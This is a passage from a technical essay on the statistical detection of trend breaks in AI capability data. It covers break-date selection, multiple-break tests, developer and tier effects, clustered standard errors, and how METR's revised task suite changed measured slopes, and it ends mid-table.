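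Other economists found the same weakness in the postwar result. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, pointed out that 1973 seems a natural break date because economists already know that slower growth followed. When they treated the date as unknown, they could no longer reject a unit root for the United States. Of the seven countries they examined, only Japan still supported Perron's kind of explanation, in which output returns to a trend line after a shock. In three of the seven, however, they found that average growth had fallen in the early 1970s even though shocks were permanent.

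Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) note in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks* that Zivot and Andrews's test allows for a break only if the series has no unit root, so neither of its hypotheses covers a series with both. Casini and Perron describe newer tests for a change in trend that work whether or not shocks are permanent. These suit AI data better because nobody knows whether an unusually strong model is a temporary deviation or a permanent gain.

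The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is an appealing break date in the same way as 1973. It is a plausible cause of faster progress, but many analysts who choose it already know that higher scores followed. A date is fixed in advance only if the analyst would have tested it whatever the scores turned out to be. The clearest way to show this is to record the date before the scores come out.

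If an analyst picks a break date because a striking model was released then, they have in effect searched all the dates by eye and chosen the most impressive one. The sup-F threshold therefore applies, even if they run only one formal test. A better remedy is to use the striking model to form a hypothesis and test it only on models released afterwards. Including the striking model in the test would count it both as the reason for the date and as evidence for it.

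### More than one break

A record with speed-ups in both 2024 and late 2025 has two breaks, and a test for one break can perform poorly on it. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for several breaks. The analyst sets a minimum length for each segment and then finds the division of the series that gives the smallest total squared error. Casini and Perron explain that a series of n observations has at most n(n + 1)/2 possible segments, so a computer can search efficiently by fitting each segment once and then finding the best combination.

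To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can find the best single break, then test whether each additional break improves the fit enough, stopping when one does not. This procedure sometimes stops too early. For example, a one-break test can miss a temporary change after which the series returns to its original pattern. Casini and Perron therefore recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a limit, such as five.

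Finding the breaks one at a time can also put them at the wrong dates. In many regressions with two breaks, the best single date converges to one of the true dates as data accumulate, and the analyst can then look for the other. Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result by Yang that this fails for breaks in a linear trend. If a capability series accelerated in April 2024 and again in October 2025, a one-break fit could therefore put the break at neither date. Estimating the two dates together avoids this.

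Small samples limit the breaks that even the joint method can detect. With 20 models and at least three in each segment, there are 15 ways to place one break and 78 ways to place two. Fitting two breaks with three separate lines means estimating three slopes, three intercepts and two dates from only 20 scores.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a simpler way to choose among trends with different numbers of breaks. It adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of poor fit, so the lowest value wins:

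$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{SSE}{n}\right) + p\ln n$$

Here p is the number of estimated parameters. In the example with 20 models, fitting separate lines lowers the first term by 20 ln(90/60) = 8.1, and each extra parameter adds ln 20 = 3.0 to BIC. If the break date was fixed in advance, the jump and the change in slope together add 6.0, so BIC is lower for the break by 2.1. If the analyst searched for the date and counts it as a third parameter, the three add 9.0, and BIC is lower for the single line by 0.9. Both differences are small. If the two descriptions were equally plausible to begin with, a difference of 2.1 corresponds to odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of the break.

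BIC also depends on counting independent observations. If an analyst interpolates the 20 scores into 1,000 daily values and the squared error falls by the same proportion, the improvement grows from 8.1 to 405, while the penalty for three parameters rises only to 21. BIC would then seem to support a break overwhelmingly, although interpolation adds no new information. Even with genuine observations, Casini and Perron report simulations in which the step-by-step tests chose the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

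### How precisely the data can date a break

An estimated break date has a margin of error, which a chart with a single vertical line doesn't show. An analyst can check how clear the date is by plotting SSE(T), the sum of squared errors for a model with a break at date T, against T. The shallower and wider the minimum, the more dates fit almost as well as the best one.

For the joined line, the break date is where the old and new lines cross. If growth increases from 8 to 15 points a year, the lines move apart by 7 points a year. Raising or lowering one of them by 1 point therefore moves the crossing by a seventh of a year, or about seven weeks. A smaller change in slope makes the date less precise.

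Formal intervals for a break date can differ widely between methods. In Hansen's example of US output, the best date was the last quarter of 1980. Bai's method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while Elliott and Müller's gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best date. The plot of SSE(T) had no clear minimum, which Hansen took as a sign of a weak break or none at all. By contrast, he found strong evidence that the volatility of output fell in 1983. Bai's interval for that date covered only three quarters, but Elliott and Müller's still ran from 1980 to 1993.

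Casini and Perron find that Bai's confidence intervals for the break date are too narrow when the break is small, and that Elliott and Müller's are more reliable but sometimes cover the whole series. Hansen recommends calculating both. If the interval spans half a year of AI releases, it will contain several models and company decisions, so a match between the estimated break date and one of them is weak evidence that it caused the change.

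### One strong model at the end

The slope ratio is least reliable when the break date is recent. Suppose a series grows at b points a year and stands at y₀ on the break date. After a further w years the old trend would reach y₀ + bw, but the latest model scores J points more. A line from the break date to that model has the slope

$$\frac{bw+J}{w} = b+\frac{J}{w}$$

Dividing by the old slope gives the slope ratio:

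$$\text{slope ratio} = 1+\frac{J}{bw}$$

The excess, J, stays the same while the window, w, gets shorter, so the ratio can become as large as one likes. With an old slope of 15 points a year and an excess of 6 points, the results are:

| Window after the break date | Gain on the old trend | Gain including the excess | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 years | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
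| 0.2 years | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |

The excess could come from a real one-time jump, a new leader or measurement error. A 2-point error, which is not unusual for a single ECI score, gives a ratio of 1.67 over a 0.2-year window.

The effect is smaller if other models after the break date lie on the old trend. Suppose four models come out at equal intervals over 0.4 years, and only the last scores 6 points above that trend. The best-fitting joined line then has a slope ratio of 1.53 instead of 2.0. Separate lines are more sensitive because the new line does not have to start where the old one ends. They give a ratio of 2.2 and a drop of 3 points at the break date. A fitted drop just before an apparent speed-up may therefore mean that the last model accounts for most of the change.

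Placing the break date just before a model that scores far above the old trend worsens the distortion, because it combines a large excess with a short window. A simple check is to refit the trend without that model. If the slope ratio falls from 2 to nearly 1, the evidence for a change in slope depends on one score. Waiting for more data also reduces the distortion, but slowly. If the excess is 6 points and the old slope is 15 points a year, the ratio from the formula takes two years to fall to 1.2.

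Hansen also describes a test that Andrews designed for changes at the end of a series. It compares how badly the last few observations fit the old trend with how badly each earlier run of the same length fits it. The p-value is the share of earlier runs that fit at least as badly. The test does not require normally distributed errors, but it needs a long history. With 20 earlier models and 4 recent ones, there are 17 earlier runs, and each one that fits at least as badly adds about 6 percentage points to the p-value. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the last four models fit worse than all 17 runs.

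## How to control for developer and model family

When a dataset pools all developers, a test can correctly detect a break in the trend without showing what caused it. Developers may have started improving faster, or the dataset may have gained more models from a developer that was already ahead. To separate these explanations, analysts add terms for developer and model family to the trend line. The terms they need depend on whose rate of improvement they want to measure.

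### Three questions about speed

An analyst may want to know how fast the best available model, a typical developer, or one particular developer improves. Each question needs different data and a different regression.

| Speed of | Models to include | Regression | If the mix of developers changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best available model | Frontier series | One trend without developer terms | The effect is part of the answer |
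| A typical developer | Comparable models from several developers | A level and a slope for each developer | The effect is an artefact |
| One developer | That developer's models | One trend with terms for model tier | No effect, but the mix of tiers can change too |

If the frontier trend bends because one developer overtakes another, a forecaster should keep the bend, but someone studying the typical developer should remove it.

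The best model and the typical developer can improve at different rates. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to frontier models alone, so their estimate of 0.55 units a year on their original scale (about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5) is a growth rate for the best model only. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. A longer list of models would narrow these gaps by itself. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the typical developer probably improved faster than the frontier did.

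### Building the regression in steps

Let y be a model's score, t its release date in years, and s the number of years since the break date, with s = 0 for earlier models. Leaving out random error, the full regression is

$$y = a_d + g_k + b_d\,t + c_d\,s$$

This is the earlier joined line, except that each developer d can have its own level a, slope b and change in slope c. The term g is the gap between model tiers, with a value for each tier k. An analyst can start with one bent line for all models and free one term at a time:

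| Regression | Level | Slope | Change in slope | Numbers to estimate with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common trend and break | Shared | Shared | Shared | 3 |
| Developer levels | Own | Shared | Shared | 7 |
| Developer slopes | Own | Own | Shared | 11 |
| Developer breaks | Own | Own | Own | 15 |
| Tier effects | Own, plus tier gaps | Own | Own | 17 with three tiers |

The simplest version fails on this invented data. Two developers, A and B, together release four models every half-year. Each developer's scores rise by exactly 10 points a year, and B's models always score 20 points more than A's. B releases one of the four models each half-year until the break date at year 1, after which its share grows.

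| Year | A's score | A's models | B's score | B's models | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 | 120 | 1 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 3 | 125 | 1 | 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 3 | 130 | 1 | 115 |
| 1.5 | 115 | 2 | 135 | 2 | 125 |
| 2 | 120 | 1 | 140 | 3 | 135 |

The average score rises by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, so a trend fitted to all the models together has a slope ratio of 2. Giving each developer its own baseline brings the ratio down to 1, because the regression then compares models only with others from the same developer. The best available score, always from one of B's models, also rises by a steady 10 points a year. The bend in the pooled line therefore doesn't reflect faster progress by the typical developer or at the frontier.

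If developers improve at different speeds, a model that gives each developer its own level but a shared slope can produce a false trend break. Suppose developer A gains 8 points a year and developer B gains 16. A releases three quarters of the models before the suspected break and B releases three quarters of those after it, and both space their releases evenly within each period. If an analyst fits this model to each period separately, the slope is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10 before the suspected break and 14 after it, a ratio of 1.4, although neither developer changed pace. Giving each developer its own slope removes this error.

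Even then, the regression assumes that each developer's progress would have continued in a straight line without the break. Raman and colleagues' findings contradict this. For 12 developers, they compared the gain from each new release with the developer's previous gap to its best rival, in categories such as coding and creative writing. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. A developer far behind therefore tends to improve quickly and then slow down as it catches up. If this slowdown coincides with a real speed-up elsewhere, the average change in slope will be too small.

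Their regression can't measure an industry-wide speed-up, because it has a separate term for every category in every quarter. Those terms absorb anything that affects all developers at once. An analyst looking for a common break has to model the trend over time more simply, usually with a line that bends once.

A shared change in slope also means that every developer speeds up by the same number of points a year, rather than by the same proportion. If developers growing by 5 and 15 points a year both gain an extra 5, their slope ratios are 2 and 1.33. An equal proportional speed-up would add three times as many points a year to the faster developer's slope. An analyst interested in slope ratios should therefore make the change proportional to each developer's earlier slope, or estimate each developer's break separately and report the spread.

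Tier effects account for differences between the model tiers in a developer's range. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) lists scores for three models in Anthropic's 4.5 generation. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus score 73.3%, 77.2% and 80.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 71.0%, 83.4% and 87.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If a record contained only Haiku models before the break and only Opus models after it, up to 16 percentage points of apparent progress on GPQA Diamond would come from the change of tier.

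### Separate estimates or partial pooling

Fixed effects give each developer its own terms in the regression, without assuming that developers resemble one another. As a result, the slope for a developer with three models is very noisy, and the slope for a developer with only one model cannot be estimated.

A mixed model treats the developers' true slopes as draws from a bell curve. It estimates the average slope and the spread around it, then moves each developer's own estimate towards the average:

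$$\text{adjusted slope} = w\,\hat b_d + (1-w)\,\bar b, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e_d^2}$$

Here b̂ is the developer's own estimated slope, b̄ is the average slope, τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes, and e is the standard error of b̂. Suppose the average is 10 points a year and τ is 3. If a developer's estimate is 20 with a standard error of 3, the estimate gets a weight of one half and the adjusted slope is 15. If the standard error is 6, the weight falls to one fifth and the adjusted slope to 12. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each developer's adjusted slope also uses data from the others.

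Partial pooling is better for estimating the typical developer's break than a single developer's. If one company has sped up and the others have not, the mixed model pulls that company's estimated break towards the others' and understates it. The spread τ is also hard to estimate from only five or six developers.

A mixed model can also leave part of a composition effect in place, because it normally assumes that a developer's level is unrelated to when it releases its models. That assumption is false in the invented record, where the stronger developer releases more models late. If the mixed model shrinks the 20-point gap between A and B to 15, the pooled slope after the break is still 12.5, a ratio of 1.25. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that economists often prefer fixed effects for this reason. Adding each developer's average t and s to the mixed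 model as extra terms largely fixes the problem, because the slopes then depend on comparisons within developers.

Studies of how performance grows with model size already use such family terms. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model family a random level but a shared slope for model size and training data. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual evaluation, also lets the slope vary, because accuracy may rise with size at a different rate in each family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) describes about 100 models with one general law, in which families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capabilities. All three relate performance to size, data or compute, so their slopes are not rates of progress over time.

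*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) analyzes 241 models using their release dates and a random intercept for each developer. Its outcome is the models' stated opinion, so its results have no bearing on the capability trend. However, one of its regressions allows the scatter around the trend to change with release date, and a regression of ECI scores needs the same flexibility.

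### When a new tier appears after the break

An analyst can separate a tier effect from a break only if the record contains the tier on both sides of the break date, or if other tiers continue past it. Suppose a developer's models score 100 at year 0 and 110 at year 1, which is the break date. At year 1.5 the developer releases its first model in a larger tier, which scores 125. The old trend would have reached 115, so there are 10 points to explain:

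$$g + 0.5\,c = 10$$

The gap between the tiers, g, could be 10 points with no speed-up, or it could be zero with a speed-up, c, of 20 points a year, which would raise the slope from 10 to 30. Every combination on the line through these two solutions fits the data equally well. Statistical software typically drops one of the two terms, and the result depends on which one it drops.

Further models in the new tier show how fast that tier improves, but not whether the first jump came from size, better methods or both. Models in the older tier are more useful. If the developer also releases an older-tier model at year 1.5 and it scores 115, the old trend has continued and the tier gap is 10. If it scores 120, the slope has risen by 10 points a year and the gap is 5. This assumes that both tiers speed up together, which may be false if the developer puts its best methods into the larger models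 first. Anthropic's Mythos tier is a real example of the problem.

### Controlling for a cause of the speed-up

Controlling for reasoning training raises a different problem, which more data would not solve. If A in the invented record instead stands for models without reasoning training and B for models with it, the pooled slope still doubles, and a term for reasoning models still brings the ratio back to 1. But it would be wrong to conclude that the speed-up was an artefact, because developers may have sped up by adopting reasoning training.

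Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, because it lies on the path between a cause and its effect. The regression estimates the whole change in speed if the analyst leaves out the reasoning term, and only the part that reasoning training does not account for if the analyst includes it. Both estimates are useful if labelled correctly. In the relabelled record, the analyst can also use them to predict that growth will probably fall back to 10 points a year once every model has reasoning training, because the apparent slope change was a level jump spread over the time developers took to adopt the method.

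The remaining change in slope may differ from the change that would have happened without reasoning training. Developers with more computing power may have adopted reasoning training earlier and also improved faster for other reasons. The reasoning term would then include some of the improvement from those other causes.

Holding training compute constant in a regression raises the same issue, because it removes any speed-up from larger training runs. That would be a mistake when measuring the total pace of progress, but it makes more sense for Anthropic's policy threshold, which distinguishes automated research from extra computing power.

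### Why a few developers give wide margins of error

Because one developer's models tend to err together, ordinary standard errors are too small. MacKinnon and colleagues give the ratio of the true variance to the ordinary one for a simple case, in which each developer has M models and ρ is the correlation between their contributions to the estimate:

$$\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{ordinary variance}} = 1+(M-1)\rho$$

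With 10 models per developer and a within-developer correlation of 0.3, the true variance is 3.7 times the ordinary estimate, so the true standard error is 1.9 times the ordinary one.

Developer levels remove only the part of this correlation that comes from errors that raise or lower all of a developer's models equally, as MacKinnon and colleagues point out. A new pretrained base, which a developer adapts into several products, raises the scores of the models built on it and leaves earlier models unchanged. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found training data sizes for 211 base models, which together underlie 770 models on the leaderboard they used. Amin counts GPT-5.4 twice, at two levels of computing effort, although both entries use the same weights and have the same SWE-bench score.

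The standard remedy is to cluster standard errors by developer. This allows any pattern of correlation among one developer's models, but it assumes that errors are independent across developers. That assumption fails if a small company adapts a Llama model from Meta, because the two developers' models then share a base.

Clustering also needs enough developers. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, 20 clusters can be enough in a very favourable case, while 200 can be too few in a bad one. The similarity of the clusters matters most. In their example, 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones provide about as much information as 5 clusters. AI records are often this uneven because a few companies release most of the models.

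The problem is worst when testing for a break in a single developer's trend. When least squares fits that developer's slope change, the developer's residuals cancel out exactly in the clustered formula, so the formula omits most of the relevant uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that when only one cluster undergoes a change, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. An analyst interested in one developer should therefore test that developer's series on its own, for example with a bootstrap that allows for correlated errors, rather than rely on an industry-wide clustered regression.

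For a break that several developers share, the wild cluster bootstrap is usually more reliable than clustered standard errors alone. It works like the bootstrap for a searched break date, with two differences. To create the artificial errors, the analyst tosses a coin for each developer, keeping all of that developer's residuals from the no-break fit on heads and reversing all their signs on tails. The analyst then compares the estimated break divided by its clustered standard error, instead of the largest F.

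Reversing the signs of all of a developer's residuals together preserves the correlation among its models. But five developers allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme result. An analyst who counts the real data as one of the patterns therefore can't get a two-sided p-value below 1 in 16, or about 6%. Drawing each developer's multiplier from six possible values instead of two increases the number of patterns to 6⁵ = 7,776. This allows smaller p-values, but the data still come from only five developers.

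With so few clusters, the method is proven to work only if developers contribute fairly similar data. *Randomization Inference* (2024) calls these conditions "rather restrictive", and a company with ten releases over two years and one with a single release hardly meet them. If only one or two developers have a break, the method usually misses real changes, whereas clustered standard errors tend to detect false ones.

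A simpler approach is to estimate the slope change separately for each developer and treat those estimates as the data. Suppose five developers have changes of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11 points a year. The average is 6 and its standard error is 1.6. With five estimates, the 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 1.6 to 10.4. This method weights each developer equally, which is appropriate when the question is about the typical developer. The interval is still too narrow if each developer's models share errors that do not average out.

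Analysts can refit the regression leaving out one developer at a time, whatever method they use. If the break disappears when one company is excluded, it depends on that company's models and is weak evidence that the typical developer's trend changed.

### What published regressions can support

Mertens and colleagues used the largest sample, 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, none of them reasoning models. Their outcome is the share of correct answers, p, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after a correction for guessing:

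$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}C+\delta_{\text{period}}+\nu_{\text{developer}}+\varepsilon$$

C is training compute, δ measures the progress that all developers share in a period, and ν is the developer's level. The left-hand side, the log-odds, stretches the ends of the scale so that a model close to 0% or 100% can still have room to move. Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. These are the period effects, relative to October 2022 to September 2023, with standard errors in brackets:

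| Sample | Models | October 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.69 (0.13) |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.23) |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.80 (0.27) |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | −0.24 (0.32) | 0.26 (0.47) |

In the full sample, all the shared progress came between the first and second periods. It was equivalent to using about 7.8 times as much compute by the second period and 7.5 times as much by the third. Among major developers, the later estimates are somewhat higher, but the margins of error are too wide to establish a further gain.

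This is weak evidence against the 2024 speed-up. Compute and reasoning models are two of the most plausible causes, but the regression holds compute constant and the sample excludes reasoning models. April 2024 also falls in the middle of a nine-month period, so the regression cannot be used to compare growth just before and after it.

Mertens and colleagues also provide a rare estimate of a composition effect at the frontier. The top model changed from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that the change of developer added only 0.3 to this gain, while greater compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and GPT-4.5's own efficiency subtracted 1.3.

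The developer effects are imprecise. Anthropic's is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.66, which, taken at face value, means Anthropic could have used compute anywhere from a fifth as efficiently as small developers to nearly 400 times as efficiently. The standard errors may also be too small, since each developer term covers a single cluster. The estimates changed little when Mertens and colleagues replaced their three periods with quarters or a curved trend. But there were too few models to test whether developer effects changed over time, so the regression holds each developer's effect constant and cannot show whether any one company sped up.

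Amin estimates separate developer slopes using 34 models from 10 developers. Each slope is the number of points that GPQA scores rise for every additional point on SWE-bench. Google's is 1.15 and DeepSeek's is 0.23. These slopes do not measure speed of improvement because the calculation does not include time, so a developer with a steep slope could be improving slowly on both benchmarks.

The fivefold difference between Google's and DeepSeek's slopes is uncertain even as a comparison of the two benchmarks. Google's slope is based on five models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash cuts it from 1.15 to 0.57. With all five, its ordinary 95% interval is about 0.05 to 2.3. DeepSeek's interval, based on four models, is about −0.05 to 0.5, so the two overlap. The slope for the whole sample, 0.51, is better supported, but it is less precise than Amin states. He gives a 95% interval of ±0.08, but the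 reported correlation of 0.72 among 34 models implies about ±0.18, even if all the models were independent. Most of the scores also come from the developers themselves.

A sample of this size could barely support a regression with developer-specific breaks. Five of the ten developers have one model each, and xAI has two, so a line with its own level and slope would fit xAI's models perfectly. The other four developers have 27 models in total. Giving each of these four its own level, slope and slope change requires 12 parameters, before adding any terms for tiers or shared bases. The sample also starts in June 2024, so it contains no models from before the reported speed-up in April.

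## What simulated data and revised scales show about detection

Nobody knows the true date or size of a speed-up in real AI progress, so researchers can't use real data to measure how often a detection method is right. Ho and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated data to which they had added a speed-up. They assumed that the scale measures ability evenly. METR's revisions of the time horizon in early 2026 show how much a slope ratio can change when the scale does.

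### Planting a speed-up in invented data

Ho and colleagues first generated the true abilities of the invented models. Their example has 600 models with random release dates between 2020 and 2030. A model released at time t has the ability

$$C = C_0 + bt + (N-1)\,b\,(t-T)\,[t \ge T] + \varepsilon$$

This is the earlier joined line, with the change in slope written as (N − 1) times the old slope b, where N is the slope ratio. The last term, ε, is normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The printed formula omits this term after the break, presumably by mistake. One unit on this scale equals roughly 23 points on the current ECI. Without a speed-up, ability in the example rises by 3.5 units in ten years, or about 8 ECI points a year.

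The example also has 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty rises at the old rate throughout. Each model has scores on a random quarter of them. The procedure drops scores below 5% or above 95%, which give little information about a model's exact ability.

Ho and colleagues then used only the scores, as they would with real data. They estimated the abilities, picked out the frontier models and fitted two connected straight lines, letting the fit choose the break date. They counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold, which appears to have been 2.

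### Fast detection and frequent false alarms

In the main illustration, growth doubles in 2027 and the method detects the change about three months later. Ho and colleagues then varied three conditions:

| Condition | Range | Effect on the time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | From half the baseline to 4 times the baseline | 4.1 times as long, on average |
| Share of models that speed up | From a quarter to all | 27% shorter |
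| Size of the speed-up | 2, 4 or 8 times the old rate | Little difference |

If detection takes three months when all models speed up, it takes about four when only a quarter do. The difference is small because the faster models soon make up most of the frontier series.

Oddly, an eightfold speed-up is hardly easier to detect than a doubling. This may be because the models quickly become too capable for the benchmarks, so the procedure discards many of their scores. The paper's appendix lists slightly different settings, including speed-ups that affect only 10% of models and release rates from 40 to 120 models a year, but gives no separate results for them.

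Three months after growth doubles, ability is only 0.09 units above the old trend, less than twice the standard deviation of a single model's error. With 60 releases a year, the formula for records with Gumbel scatter implies only about four new frontier models in that time. The method can respond within three months because it compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold and ignores the ratio's margin of error.

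However, the method often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data without any speed-up, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A footnote refers to the appendix for details, but the appendix has none, so it is unclear which conditions produce the most false alarms.

At the average false-alarm rate of 38%, a positive result is weak evidence of a speed-up. Even if the method caught every real speed-up, a positive result would multiply the odds that a speed-up had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a prior probability of 20% to 40%. At the best false-alarm rate, 14%, it would rise to 64%.

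The threshold is also hard to justify. A true doubling has a slope ratio of exactly 2, so random error decides whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold of 2. The real record gave 1.95, just below the threshold. A better threshold would be the slope ratio that only 5% of simulated series without a break exceed. Ho and colleagues call their own method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend using it only to flag possible speed-ups for further study. They also suggest sequential tests, which control the overall false-alarm rate when an analyst retests the data after every release.

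### What the simulation leaves out

The false-alarm rate comes from simulated data in which progress follows one straight line. The simulation includes none of the composition effects that can bend real frontier trends, so the rate for real data could well be higher.

Releases arrive at a constant average rate in each simulated record, whereas the number of real contenders for the frontier has grown from one to 13 a quarter since 2023. The simulated models are also unusually close together, so almost all of them are contenders. Their error is 0.05 units, or about 1 ECI point, while the models that Epoch AI lists for the second quarter of 2026 have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points.

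The simulation also doesn't include developers. When only a quarter of the models speed up, they start level with the others and can take the lead at once, whereas a real developer may start well behind. In the earlier example, where a developer doubled its pace while 15 points behind the leader, the frontier took almost two years to bend, not four months. The simulated models' errors are unrelated, unlike those of real models from the same family.

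Each series with a planted break has one lasting change in slope, and the method always fits exactly one break. Ho and colleagues did not test it on series with two breaks or on level jumps, which can look like a change in slope when the fitted line segments must join. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would find a second speed-up in late 2025 after one in 2024.

Even the assumption that errors follow a bell curve is uncertain. Three statistical tests rejected a bell curve for the scatter in the real data, and one did not. This may matter for the frontier, because the shape of the upper tail determines how far the best models stand out.

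### When the scale itself bends

The simulation also avoids the more basic problem that real ability has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues knew the true abilities of their invented models, but for real models, nobody can show that going from 120 to 130 on the ECI is the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. The size of each step depends on the logistic curve and on the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark.

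A simple formula shows what an uneven scale does to a trend. Let g be the function that turns true ability C into a measured score, and let g′ be the number of points the score rises per unit of ability. Then

$$\text{measured slope ratio} = \frac{g'(C_{\text{after}})}{g'(C_{\text{before}})} \times \text{true slope ratio}$$

If g′, the rate at which the score rises per unit of ability, is the same everywhere, it cancels out of the measured ratio. But if g′ is 1.5 times as large after the break, steady progress gives a measured ratio of 1.5, and a true ratio of 1.3 gives a measured ratio of 1.95.

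*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives a small example of how the choice of scale changes the result, comparing six models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point gap between models on the old test corresponded to a gap of 1.31 points on the new one. In log-odds, the ratio was 0.98, so the gaps appeared about equal on the two tests. With logarithms of the scores, it was 1.98. The two tests also differ in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scale, but all three calculations use the same data.

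The time horizon is measured in minutes, but equal increases in minutes need not represent equal gains in ability, and neither need equal multiples. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, but on a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings. People may need exponentially more time as tasks get harder, in which case an exponential trend in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability.

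This matters for 2024 because both measures appear to speed up that year, and Ho and colleagues treat the agreement as support for their finding. Benchmark design may explain the agreement. Of the 39 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' lists, 17 came out by November 2023 and the other 22 came out in or after April 2024, the month of their estimated break. Many of the newer ones test coding, mathematics or long sequences of steps, the skills developers train reasoning models for. An index that gives more weight to these skills will rise faster even if other abilities improve at the old rate.

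METR's tasks could produce a similar bend. The current suite combines 66 very short tasks with 162 mostly longer ones. A long task often requires many steps to go right, so a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 67%. The measured pace of progress could therefore change as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

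An experiment described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives direct evidence that one logistic curve does not fit METR's whole range of tasks. A researcher changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

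### How well the 2024 finding withstands the objection

New benchmarks do not automatically create a bend in the ECI trend, because older models can take them too. When models from before and after 2024 take the same tests, comparing them does not depend on when the tests came out. Unlike the ECI, METR's measure has a reference outside AI scores, because METR sets the horizontal positions of most tasks by timing people.

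To check their choices, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the data can't show which curve is correct. They report the quality of the fit but not the slope ratio, so this check does not show whether the 2024 break still appears with the straight line. They also dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, but this check tests average growth and not the break.

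A third check gives a rough limit on how much of the break could come from tuning models to published benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared two groups of recent benchmarks, 9 whose results AI companies publish and 10 whose results they do not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real and appeared entirely between April 2024 and GPT-5's release in August 2025, removing it would lower the slope ratio from 1.95 to about 1.7. Such tuning therefore probably accounts for only a minor part of the break. But this check would not detect the effect of a skill that developers improve and benchmark designers favour, because that would raise scores in both groups.

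Separate trends for each developer are a more direct test. If the ECI is stretched above 130 points, each developer's trend will steepen when its own models reach 130, so the trend for a developer that gets there a year later will steepen a year later. An industry-wide speed-up would steepen all developers' trends at about the same date, whatever their scores. Analysts could also refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024, although too few of these are still hard enough for recent models.

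The objection makes the agreement between the two measures much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, but it doesn't show that the 2024 speed-up is an artefact. The objection matters less for forecasting the time horizon itself, because the forecast doesn't require the horizon to be proportional to some deeper quantity.

### How METR's new tasks changed the slope

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, so the old and new scales can be compared on some of the same models. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also switched to different testing software, which had a smaller effect than the task changes.

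METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the tools they use to attempt tasks. The measured time horizon fell by 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The table shows how this affects the slope between three models, dating GPT-2's release to February 2019 and measuring each slope directly from one model to the next.

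| | Old tasks | New tasks |
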